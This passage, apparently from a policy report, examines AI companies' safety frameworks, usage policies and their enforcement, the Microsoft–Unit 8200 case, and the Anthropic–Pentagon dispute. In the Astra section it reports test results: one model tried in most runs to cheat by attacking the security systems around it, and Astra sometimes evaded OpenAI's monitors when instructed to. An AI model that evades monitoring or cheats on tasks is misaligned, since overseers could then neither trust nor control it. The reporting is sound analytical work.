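- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

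If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon might fall well short of that, and then neither promise to delay would apply to it.

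The appendix also leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and only some of them are careful. In that case, Anthropic could not show that it was far ahead or that all its competitors were safe, so it would be free to continue. Under the old footnote, Anthropic could justify lowering its safeguards only if a competitor was reckless, but now it doesn't have to delay unless it has strong evidence about its competitors.

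#### The defence and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, defended it in a personal post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the old policy worked well when it set demanding but reachable goals, such as making models harder to trick into helping with weapons. But when a goal looked unreachable in time, he thought the policy gave people a reason to interpret its requirements leniently so that the company would not have to stop. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said openly that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises.

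Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time magazine that he worried about danger rising gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold with a promise to stop at least creates such a moment. Other critics replied that people had trusted Anthropic, and some had gone to work there, because they believed it would stop if it had to. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression.

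Karnofsky is right that an impossible requirement can encourage people to cheat, and withdrawing a promise in advance is more honest than breaking it during a crisis. But the collective-action argument is weaker than it looks. Its first step resembles the excuse Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway. The second and third are predictions, and they are much more plausible for a pause of a year than for a pause of a month. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still released its most capable model in early September. A leading developer that stopped and explained why might also persuade a government to act.

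Even if every step of the argument is correct, it supports only an exception for reckless competitors, which the old policy already had. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and required its board to approve each use of the exception. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to do that, and the statement gives outsiders no commitment to hold Anthropic to.

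### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI's framework still contains its promise to halt, but it also contains the exception described earlier, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. To use the exception, OpenAI must also share information supporting its claim that it is still more protective than the competitor.

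The conditions are better than none, particularly the duty to announce the change. But two of them become easier to meet as the industry becomes less safe. Staying more protective than the competitor is a low standard if the competitor has almost no safeguards. And as the number of dangerous models already available grows, one more will seem to add less to the overall risk.

Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under the ordinary procedure, its advisory group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look adequate without anyone invoking the exception, and the duty to announce would not apply.

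### What happened with Astra

Astra tested OpenAI's promise to halt, because it reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI had written down the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception for Astra.

People had already noticed this gap. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the new version was not "much of a commitment" and pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

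On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It also listed new security controls, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model, and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them. The framework required a halt, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development.

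OpenAI could defend this by arguing that the list of controls was the missing specification, which would mean the halt began and ended on the same day. It could also argue that "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI published that finding only on 1 September, in the post where it also judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Both readings are possible, and under either, the promise to halt never stopped all work on Astra.

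The two-week training pause does not settle the matter, because OpenAI describes it in its September account as a response to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI did a lot of work in those weeks. By its own figures, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also added software that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task.

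But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Overall, Astra was still less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

Without a standard set in advance, nobody can say whether these results were good enough. A 91.5% refusal rate might have passed comfortably or failed badly, and the drop in monitorability might have ruled out a release. OpenAI chose the safeguards, saw the results and then decided they were sufficient. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards as improvised when they were needed.

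OpenAI can fairly reply that safeguards are hard to specify for abilities no model yet has. Anthropic stopped listing controls for future models for a similar reason. OpenAI also learned things from the Hugging Face incident that it could not have written into a framework in April 2025. Even so, it could have published provisional pass marks on 7 August, before most of the safeguards were ready to test. Outsiders could then have compared the test results with pass marks that OpenAI had not adjusted to fit them.

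If OpenAI did break its promise to halt, the direct cost was small. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating the framework it writes to satisfy state law. OpenAI's promise is in its separate Preparedness Framework but, according to Not For Private Gain, not in the one it wrote for California.

OpenAI later proposed a stricter rule, writing in September that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. In November it described its defences at each stage from research to public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to these practices should check whether the framework now includes them and still contains the promise to halt.

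### Why promises weaken

A company usually makes a promise when keeping it is cheap. Suppose that a firm cares only about money. It will keep its promise only if

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from breaking the promise.

In this example with invented figures, a vendor could earn $200 million by secretly crossing a red line, and would lose $500 million if anyone found out. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected loss is $150 million, so the vendor crosses the line. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is $250 million, so the vendor doesn't cross it. The expected loss equals the gain when the chance is 40%.

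The same calculation shows how a promise can fail even if nobody at the company becomes less honest. If the gain from breaking the promise was only $100 million when the vendor made it, a 30% chance of detection was enough to deter the vendor from breaking it. Once the market grew and the gain doubled, the same chance was no longer enough. Military AI was a much smaller business in 2018 than in 2025, and a company loses more by pausing when its competitors are only weeks behind.

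A vendor that can rewrite its own rules has a cheaper option than breaking them. If announcing the change would cost it $50 million in bad publicity, it can drop the promise, accept that loss and still collect the $200 million. Google and Anthropic both rewrote their promises. Better monitoring would not have prevented this, because neither company was hiding a breach.

A promise is protected against rewriting only if changing it is slow or difficult. A company could commit to giving six months' notice before weakening a red line, so that staff, customers and governments have time to object. It could also give an outsider a say in the change, much as OpenAI's agreement with California does for the powers of its safety committee.

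This calculation includes only the vendor's own losses, so a release that endangers thousands of strangers can still look profitable. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but employees may refuse to do the work. Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested, although no law required it to. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and a company that breaks a promise they care about may lose them to a competitor.

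The $500 million includes part of the effect on reputation, but a single figure understates it. A vendor known for keeping expensive promises can win customers for years, while people may discount everything else a vendor publishes after it drops a promise. Some readers probably trust Anthropic's later promises less because of the February rewrite, even though the company explained it openly.

Some people also keep a promise because they think it's right. Anthropic's refusal to drop two of its restrictions for the Pentagon is hard to explain by money alone. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and no regulator had required the monitoring. But outsiders can't check what people believe, and those beliefs may change while the promise still stands. Pichai was Google's chief executive both when the company published its pledges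 and when it removed them.

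## Usage policies: how restrictions on customers are written and enforced

A vendor's promises about its own conduct don't stop a customer from using its model to stalk someone. Vendors try to prevent such harm with usage policies. Kevin Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, compared the policies of 30 AI developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) and counted 127 different restrictions. He found that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely explained how they enforced their rules. He also found that some rules protected the developers themselves by barring competitors from using their models.

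Rules against competitors have since become more detailed. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers may not use its models to help train a substitute for them, even by grading the substitute's answers during training. OpenAI argues that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The risk is real, but the rule also protects OpenAI's sales, even from competing models that are safe.

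Vendors have also changed when they check customers. In its early years OpenAI reviewed applications before they launched, and in February 2021 it said it would not allow tools for generating tweets. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and a month later it stopped asking them to register their applications, relying on monitoring instead. Microsoft once required every business that wanted OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service, to register and win approval, according to its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, but it later limited that requirement to certain services. In 2026 advance checks returned for a few risky uses. Customers now need OpenAI's approval for police and intelligence work, and for any service that gives other people direct access to its models.

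### Bans, conditions and exceptions

A usage policy mostly lists things that no customer may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks such policies. The policy bans weapons development, malware, fraud, child sexual abuse material and fake grassroots campaigns, among much else. Businesses and consumers have faced the same basic bans since Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) merged two separate lists.

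Anthropic lets customers use its model, Claude, for some risky purposes if they meet certain conditions. It names eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which a recommendation about a particular person can do serious harm. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the customer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. A hospital that used Claude to rank patients on a waiting list would need a suitable member of staff to check the ranking, and would have to tell the patients that AI was involved. An insurer can skip the human review when it pays a claim in full, but not when it pays half, because the claimant might have grounds to object.

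Anthropic applies similar conditions to machines that a model controls. Someone qualified must be able to watch the machine and stop it, and the limits on its speed or force must not depend on the model. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited the company's high-risk requirements to uses that consumers see directly. The current version applies them to anyone who makes a high-risk recommendation, including an employer who ranks job candidates internally.

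The other vendors also require human involvement but define it less precisely. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions made "without human supervision" in high-risk areas if they seriously harm a person's rights. OpenAI requires "human review", and Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct asks for "appropriate human oversight". A clerk who approves 300 automated rejections an hour might count as supervision under Google's rule but would probably not meet Anthropic's, because the clerk lacks expertise and doesn't review the cases meaningfully.

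All four vendors can make exceptions. Anthropic offers verification programmes for security specialists and life scientists whose legitimate work its safeguards would otherwise block. It may also write different restrictions into contracts with governments if it judges the remaining protections adequate, although the Pentagon later demanded that it allow every lawful use. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case to named partners, but even approved security agencies may not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Google's clause is the broadest because it lets the company waive any rule when the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. None of the four policies commits the vendor to publishing its exceptions, so outsiders cannot be sure whether a vendor has allowed someone a use that its policy bans.

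### Four hard examples

The policies differ most on uses that are harmful in some hands and valuable in others.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice for a particular patient | Needs review by a qualified person, and the patient must know AI was used | A tool that gives it to others needs a licensed professional's involvement | No specific rule on advice; harmful automated decisions need supervision | Needs human oversight if a decision could cause harm |
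| Honest persuasion by an election campaign | Not banned | Banned | Not banned | Not banned, but no cloned voices or images of politicians |
| Face recognition by police | Banned | Live identification in public banned; other police work needs approval | No specific rule; tracking people without consent banned | Banned for US state and local police, and in real time on mobile cameras everywhere |
| Security testing with the owner's permission | Allowed; some work needs verification | Not banned; malicious activity is | No specific exemption from the ban on malware and phishing | Not banned; unlawful attacks are |

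OpenAI's rule on medical advice covers people who build or offer a tool for others, so someone who asks a chatbot about their own rash doesn't break it. An app that diagnoses rashes for paying customers with no doctor involved would break both OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's. The two companies' policies had already become more similar in 2025. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, notes that California and other states were passing similar laws on health care.

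OpenAI's ban on political campaigning is easier to apply than a ban on deception, because nobody has to judge whether a leaflet is true. But it also stops a town council candidate from getting help with an accurate leaflet. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft allow campaign material unless it is deceptive, which seems fairer to small campaigns but much harder to enforce. Microsoft also has an unusual rule against simulating a politician's voice or image, even with the politician's consent, so a candidate who has lost her voice could not use Microsoft's services to restore it for a speech.

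Microsoft bans American state and local police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. The ban does not cover federal agencies such as the FBI, but they would still need Microsoft's approval to identify people by their faces. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition* reports that in May 2024 the company left out the words "for facial recognition purposes", so for a short time it seemed to have banned American police from the service altogether.

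Restrictions on security testing are difficult to enforce because a request to find the weak point in a login page looks the same whether or not the person asking owns the site. The model can't check whether they have permission. Anthropic verifies users instead and adjusts its safeguards for those who pass. This is sensible, although a verified tester can still lie about a particular target.

### How a rule reaches the end user

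Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who reach Claude through a cloud reseller and to the end users of products built on Claude. Many of these people have never dealt with Anthropic, so the companies in between have to pass the rules on. *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, assigns this duty to the company that builds the application, which must write the model provider's restrictions into its own customer terms and monitor whether customers follow them.

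One product can be subject to several sets of rules. Optro, a software company whose AI features rely on Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, directs customers to each supplier's policy in a one-page list, *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026). Resellers also add their own rules. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the company's code of conduct has since June also applied to other companies' models that customers run on Azure. If customers cannot tell which model answers a given request, they can be sure of complying only by following the strictest rule on every point.

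Microsoft calls its division of work with customers "shared responsibility" and separates three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. With a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft runs the first two layers, but the customer still has to train staff, control access and check the output, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*. A customer who builds an application on Microsoft's platform is also responsible for the application's design and safety system, while one who rents only the machines is responsible for nearly everything.

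Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on Azure and sells it to a supermarket chain. The tool has a manager review each rejection, but the chain switches this step off, and the tool rejects 400 applicants overnight. The chain misused the tool, but the builder probably failed too, because Microsoft's code requires applications to have suitable human oversight and the builder made it optional. Microsoft would act against the builder, because that is who its contract is with, but cutting off the builder would also cut off every other company that uses the tool.

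The shared-responsibility model assigns tasks but does not settle who is legally at fault. The rejected applicants' claims would depend on employment and discrimination law, not on the model, and a court might hold the supermarket liable for something that Microsoft's diagram assigns to the builder. A buyer can still use the model before signing, by going through the layers and asking who will carry out each task.

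### Enforcement, from sign-up to appeal

Some checks happen before a customer can use a sensitive feature. Anthropic asks some individuals for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, and some organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images. Anthropic is introducing the checks for only a few uses, so most people who break its rules will not have verified their identity.

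Software then checks how customers use the models. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort content by type), models that reason about a conversation, and tools that recognise known illegal images. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google similarly scans use of its models, and its staff look more closely at projects with repeated suspicious activity. Microsoft updated its terms in May 2026 to cover automated classifiers. Software is necessary at this scale, but it often cannot tell a real threat from one in a crime novel.

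People therefore review the harder cases. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* that reviewers look at the context to decide whether someone broke the rules and whether they may commit violence. OpenAI can then close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. In serious cases it can also tell the police.

A shooting in Canada showed how much depends on the reviewers' judgement. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account for possible violence, and human reviewers considered banning it and reporting it to the police. OpenAI later told a Canadian minister that it had banned the account but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that it required for a police report. Police allege that in February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's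 *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had returned to ChatGPT with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her.

Nobody can know whether a police report would have prevented the killings, and a company that reported every disturbing conversation would send the police to many innocent people's homes. But the rule OpenAI enforced covered the use of its own service, and a ban did nothing about the danger the person posed to others. The person's second account also suggests that a ban has little effect if the vendor doesn't know who its users are. OpenAI later promised to improve its detection and its procedure for contacting the police.

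Most violations lead to milder action. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their access, suspend them or close their accounts. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to companies that build on Claude depend on the amount of violating activity across the company's whole account. A company with 10,000 users who follow the rules and 50 who break them could receive a warning that covers the whole account, which gives it a strong reason to find the 50 itself. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies the user, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the person's whole Google account. Those restrictions could be a much heavier penalty than losing access to a chatbot.

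Users banned by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can appeal, but the company that banned them decides the appeal. Microsoft's code of conduct lets the company cut off access at its "sole discretion" and does not mention appeals.

### What the published figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), more than sixteen times the 690,000 it reported for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million.

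This does not mean that sixteen times as many people misused Claude. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its other terms or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and one person with a script can open thousands of accounts. The company doesn't break the total down by reason, so it could be mostly dangerous users or mostly fake sign-ups.

The appeals are a little more informative. Anthropic received 398,000 in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. That is a lot of wrongly closed accounts, but less than 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate is probably higher than 0.4%, because some people with a good case never appeal, but it is probably well below 11%, because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal than people who run fake accounts.

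According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with Anthropic's 15,079. The gap may reflect the size of ChatGPT's audience more than any difference in vigilance. OpenAI also describes individual investigations. In February it announced bans on accounts linked to romance scammers, to Chinese law enforcement and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). These cases show that OpenAI investigates misuse, but the company chooses which cases to publish.

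In early December 2026, no total of banned accounts comparable to Anthropic's was easy to find from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. The missing figures that would most help a business buyer are how many business customers a vendor warned or cut off, why, and how many exceptions it granted. Anthropic's total covers none of these, so Klyman's complaint about enforcement is still largely justified, even though one vendor now publishes its mistakes as well as its bans.

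### Use that the vendor cannot see

Vendors need to see what customers do to enforce their usage policies, but many customers pay for a service in which the vendor sees as little as possible. A hospital, for example, has good reason to insist that nobody at an AI company reads its patients' records. Vendors usually delete business customers' data after a set period, often 30 days, and some agree to store nothing. Microsoft offers approved customers modified abuse monitoring. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator may have no record of what a customer did months earlier.

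A reseller can also make a usage policy harder to enforce. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting other companies' models, that the developers of those models cannot see their prompts. Anthropic's policy applies to customers who use Claude through Bedrock, but Amazon is better placed to notice violations, so Anthropic depends on a partner that earns money from those same customers.

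Vendors have least control over models that anyone can download. Once a user has a copy, the developer cannot monitor it, suspend it or take it back, and the user can often retrain it to stop refusing requests. The licence is then nearly the only restraint. Some licences require anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions on its use, as BigScience, a research collaboration, did when it released its BLOOM model in 2022. Other developers do not restrict use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that permits any use.

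Meta's experience shows that a licence can do little to stop a determined user. Its terms for Llama, a family of downloadable models, banned military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and violated its policy, but it had no account to close and little prospect of enforcing a contract against a foreign army. Reuters learned of the project from the researchers' own published papers, and without them it would probably have gone unnoticed.

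Licences can still restrain some users, but they work best on those who were least likely to do serious harm. A bank or a listed manufacturer has something to lose because it can be sued, and its lawyers will read the terms before its engineers download anything.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of its service to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main electronic intelligence unit and a customer that had been very hard to observe.

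Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products after employees protested. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. But it said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. Some of the intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the military prepare air strikes. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. The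 reporters traced the project to a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Microsoft replied that Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit planned to store.

Nine days later Microsoft announced a second inquiry, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The company acknowledged that its standard terms would prohibit storing calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian also reported that some executives feared employees in Israel had not been fully open during the first review.

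The investigators did not look at the recordings because, according to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the company had promised customers not to read their content. They used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages between staff. From these, investigators could tell that the Israeli defence ministry was using a great deal of storage in the Netherlands and buying AI services, but not what was in the files.

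On 25 September Smith told employees that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He credited the newspaper with information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining itself. The company's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

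The cut-off may have had little effect on the surveillance, since Microsoft could withdraw only its own services. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

The case is still good evidence that a vendor will sometimes enforce its rules against a powerful government customer, though doing so can take a lot of outside help. After the first review found nothing, journalists told the company where to look, and a second review found the problem within weeks. But billing records had shown the unusual storage all along. A vendor that promises not to read customers' files can still ask why a military intelligence agency needs so much storage, and can make the answer a condition of the sale.

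### Private companies as rule-makers

Critics object that usage policies give private companies a power that belongs to governments. A few American firms decide whether a campaign may use AI to write leaflets, whether a police force may use it to identify a suspect, and which researchers may test a weakness. These firms are unelected and can change the rules at short notice. Customers must answer to the vendor but have no comparable way to question it.

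The simplest reply is that a supplier may choose what to sell and to whom. Microsoft declined to store Israel's recordings of telephone calls, but did not forbid Israel to make them. A customer who dislikes one vendor's rules can go to another, as Unit 8200 apparently planned to, or download a model with no restrictions. This reply is convincing for a customer who wants to produce honest election leaflets, since three of the four vendors don't ban them. It is weaker for a company that has spent two years building its product on one model and cannot move quickly.

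Vendors can also point out that legislatures move slowly, and that someone has to decide in the meantime whether to help with a request for malware. Having no policy would also be a decision, and usually a worse one. A usage policy cannot make legal what the law forbids, so a legislature that thinks vendors are too permissive can overrule them, but it would find it much harder to make a company sell to a customer the company distrusts.

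These replies justify having rules, but not the way vendors apply them. The same company writes the rule, investigates the customer, decides the case, hears any appeal and grants exceptions that it need not disclose. Some rules also make it harder for outsiders to check the company. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" of its services, and Anthropic bans attempts to get around its safeguards without permission, so researchers may lose access for testing whether the safeguards work. Klyman warned in 2024 that strict enforcement could keep out researchers in this way.

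Vendors could fix much of this at little cost by giving reasons for each ban, publishing the categories of exception they have granted, and promising not to punish researchers who report what they find. They could also send disputed bans of business customers to an outside panel whose decisions are binding, as Meta does with disputed posts, since few individual accounts are worth much to a vendor.

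## When a government customer rejects the restrictions: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to keep using Anthropic's models under two of the company's restrictions. Anthropic would not drop them, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. The dispute led to two court rulings under different laws, with opposite outcomes.

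### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for this work, and by January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and fire without a person deciding.

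For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, then traded emails and draft contract language for three months.

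Amodei defended the ban on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given how grave a mistake could be. He defended the ban on surveillance by arguing that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor.

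Two events in January made agreement harder. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon also heard that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

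### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

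Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first applied to an American company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

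### What the other vendors accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to extracts that OpenAI published, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but the system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI soon added a term prohibiting intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo.

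That was a rival's judgement, but OpenAI's wording on weapons does differ from Anthropic's in an important way. It gives the Pentagon a contractual reason to follow its own policy on human control. But if the Pentagon changed that policy so that some weapon no longer needed human control, OpenAI's restriction would no longer cover that weapon, unless a law or regulation still required it. Anthropic's ban would remain until Anthropic agreed to change it.

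Chaedrol's Washington Horizon (2026), a newsletter, reports that Hegseth's January order gave officials 180 days to add the "any lawful use" clause, which would affect existing agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Google, which had dropped its pledge against weapons work the year before, made its agreement with the Pentagon in April. The order shows what the Pentagon wanted from Google and xAI, but an outsider would need to see the signed contracts to know whether either company obtained any limits.

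### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under one of them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She reasoned that Anthropic's public statements about military AI were protected and that punishment this severe would deter an ordinary company from speaking. The government's own documents linked the punishment to the speech. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

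The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

She also held that the government should have let Anthropic respond first, partly because Michael's memo contained a basic technical error. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. By the summer the government had stopped defending Michael's claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

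Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any vendor, and she did not order it to buy Claude. Anthropic welcomed the ruling and said it wanted to work "productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The appeals court's 2–1 decision

The D.C. Circuit reviewed the other designation and upheld it on 25 September. The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference.

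| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

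1. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the person's motive.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and on more than one occasion its restrictions had stopped work that government users requested.
3. Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use, but it shapes each new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions.
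4. The dispute over the overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.
5. Hegseth could therefore make a clean break without examining every possible use of Claude.

The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its advocacy. It also held that Anthropic's chance to object after the exclusion was enough.

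Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic, by contrast, had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow. She warned that whichever vendor replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

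Henderson's reading seems better. Every major vendor trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, so under the majority's definition every major vendor manipulates its products. The majority could answer that the secretary must also find the exclusion necessary and conclude that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority did not require him to examine individual uses closely, so these requirements may not restrain a secretary much.

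The California record also contained little evidence that Claude had failed government users. The incident the government cited repeatedly involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

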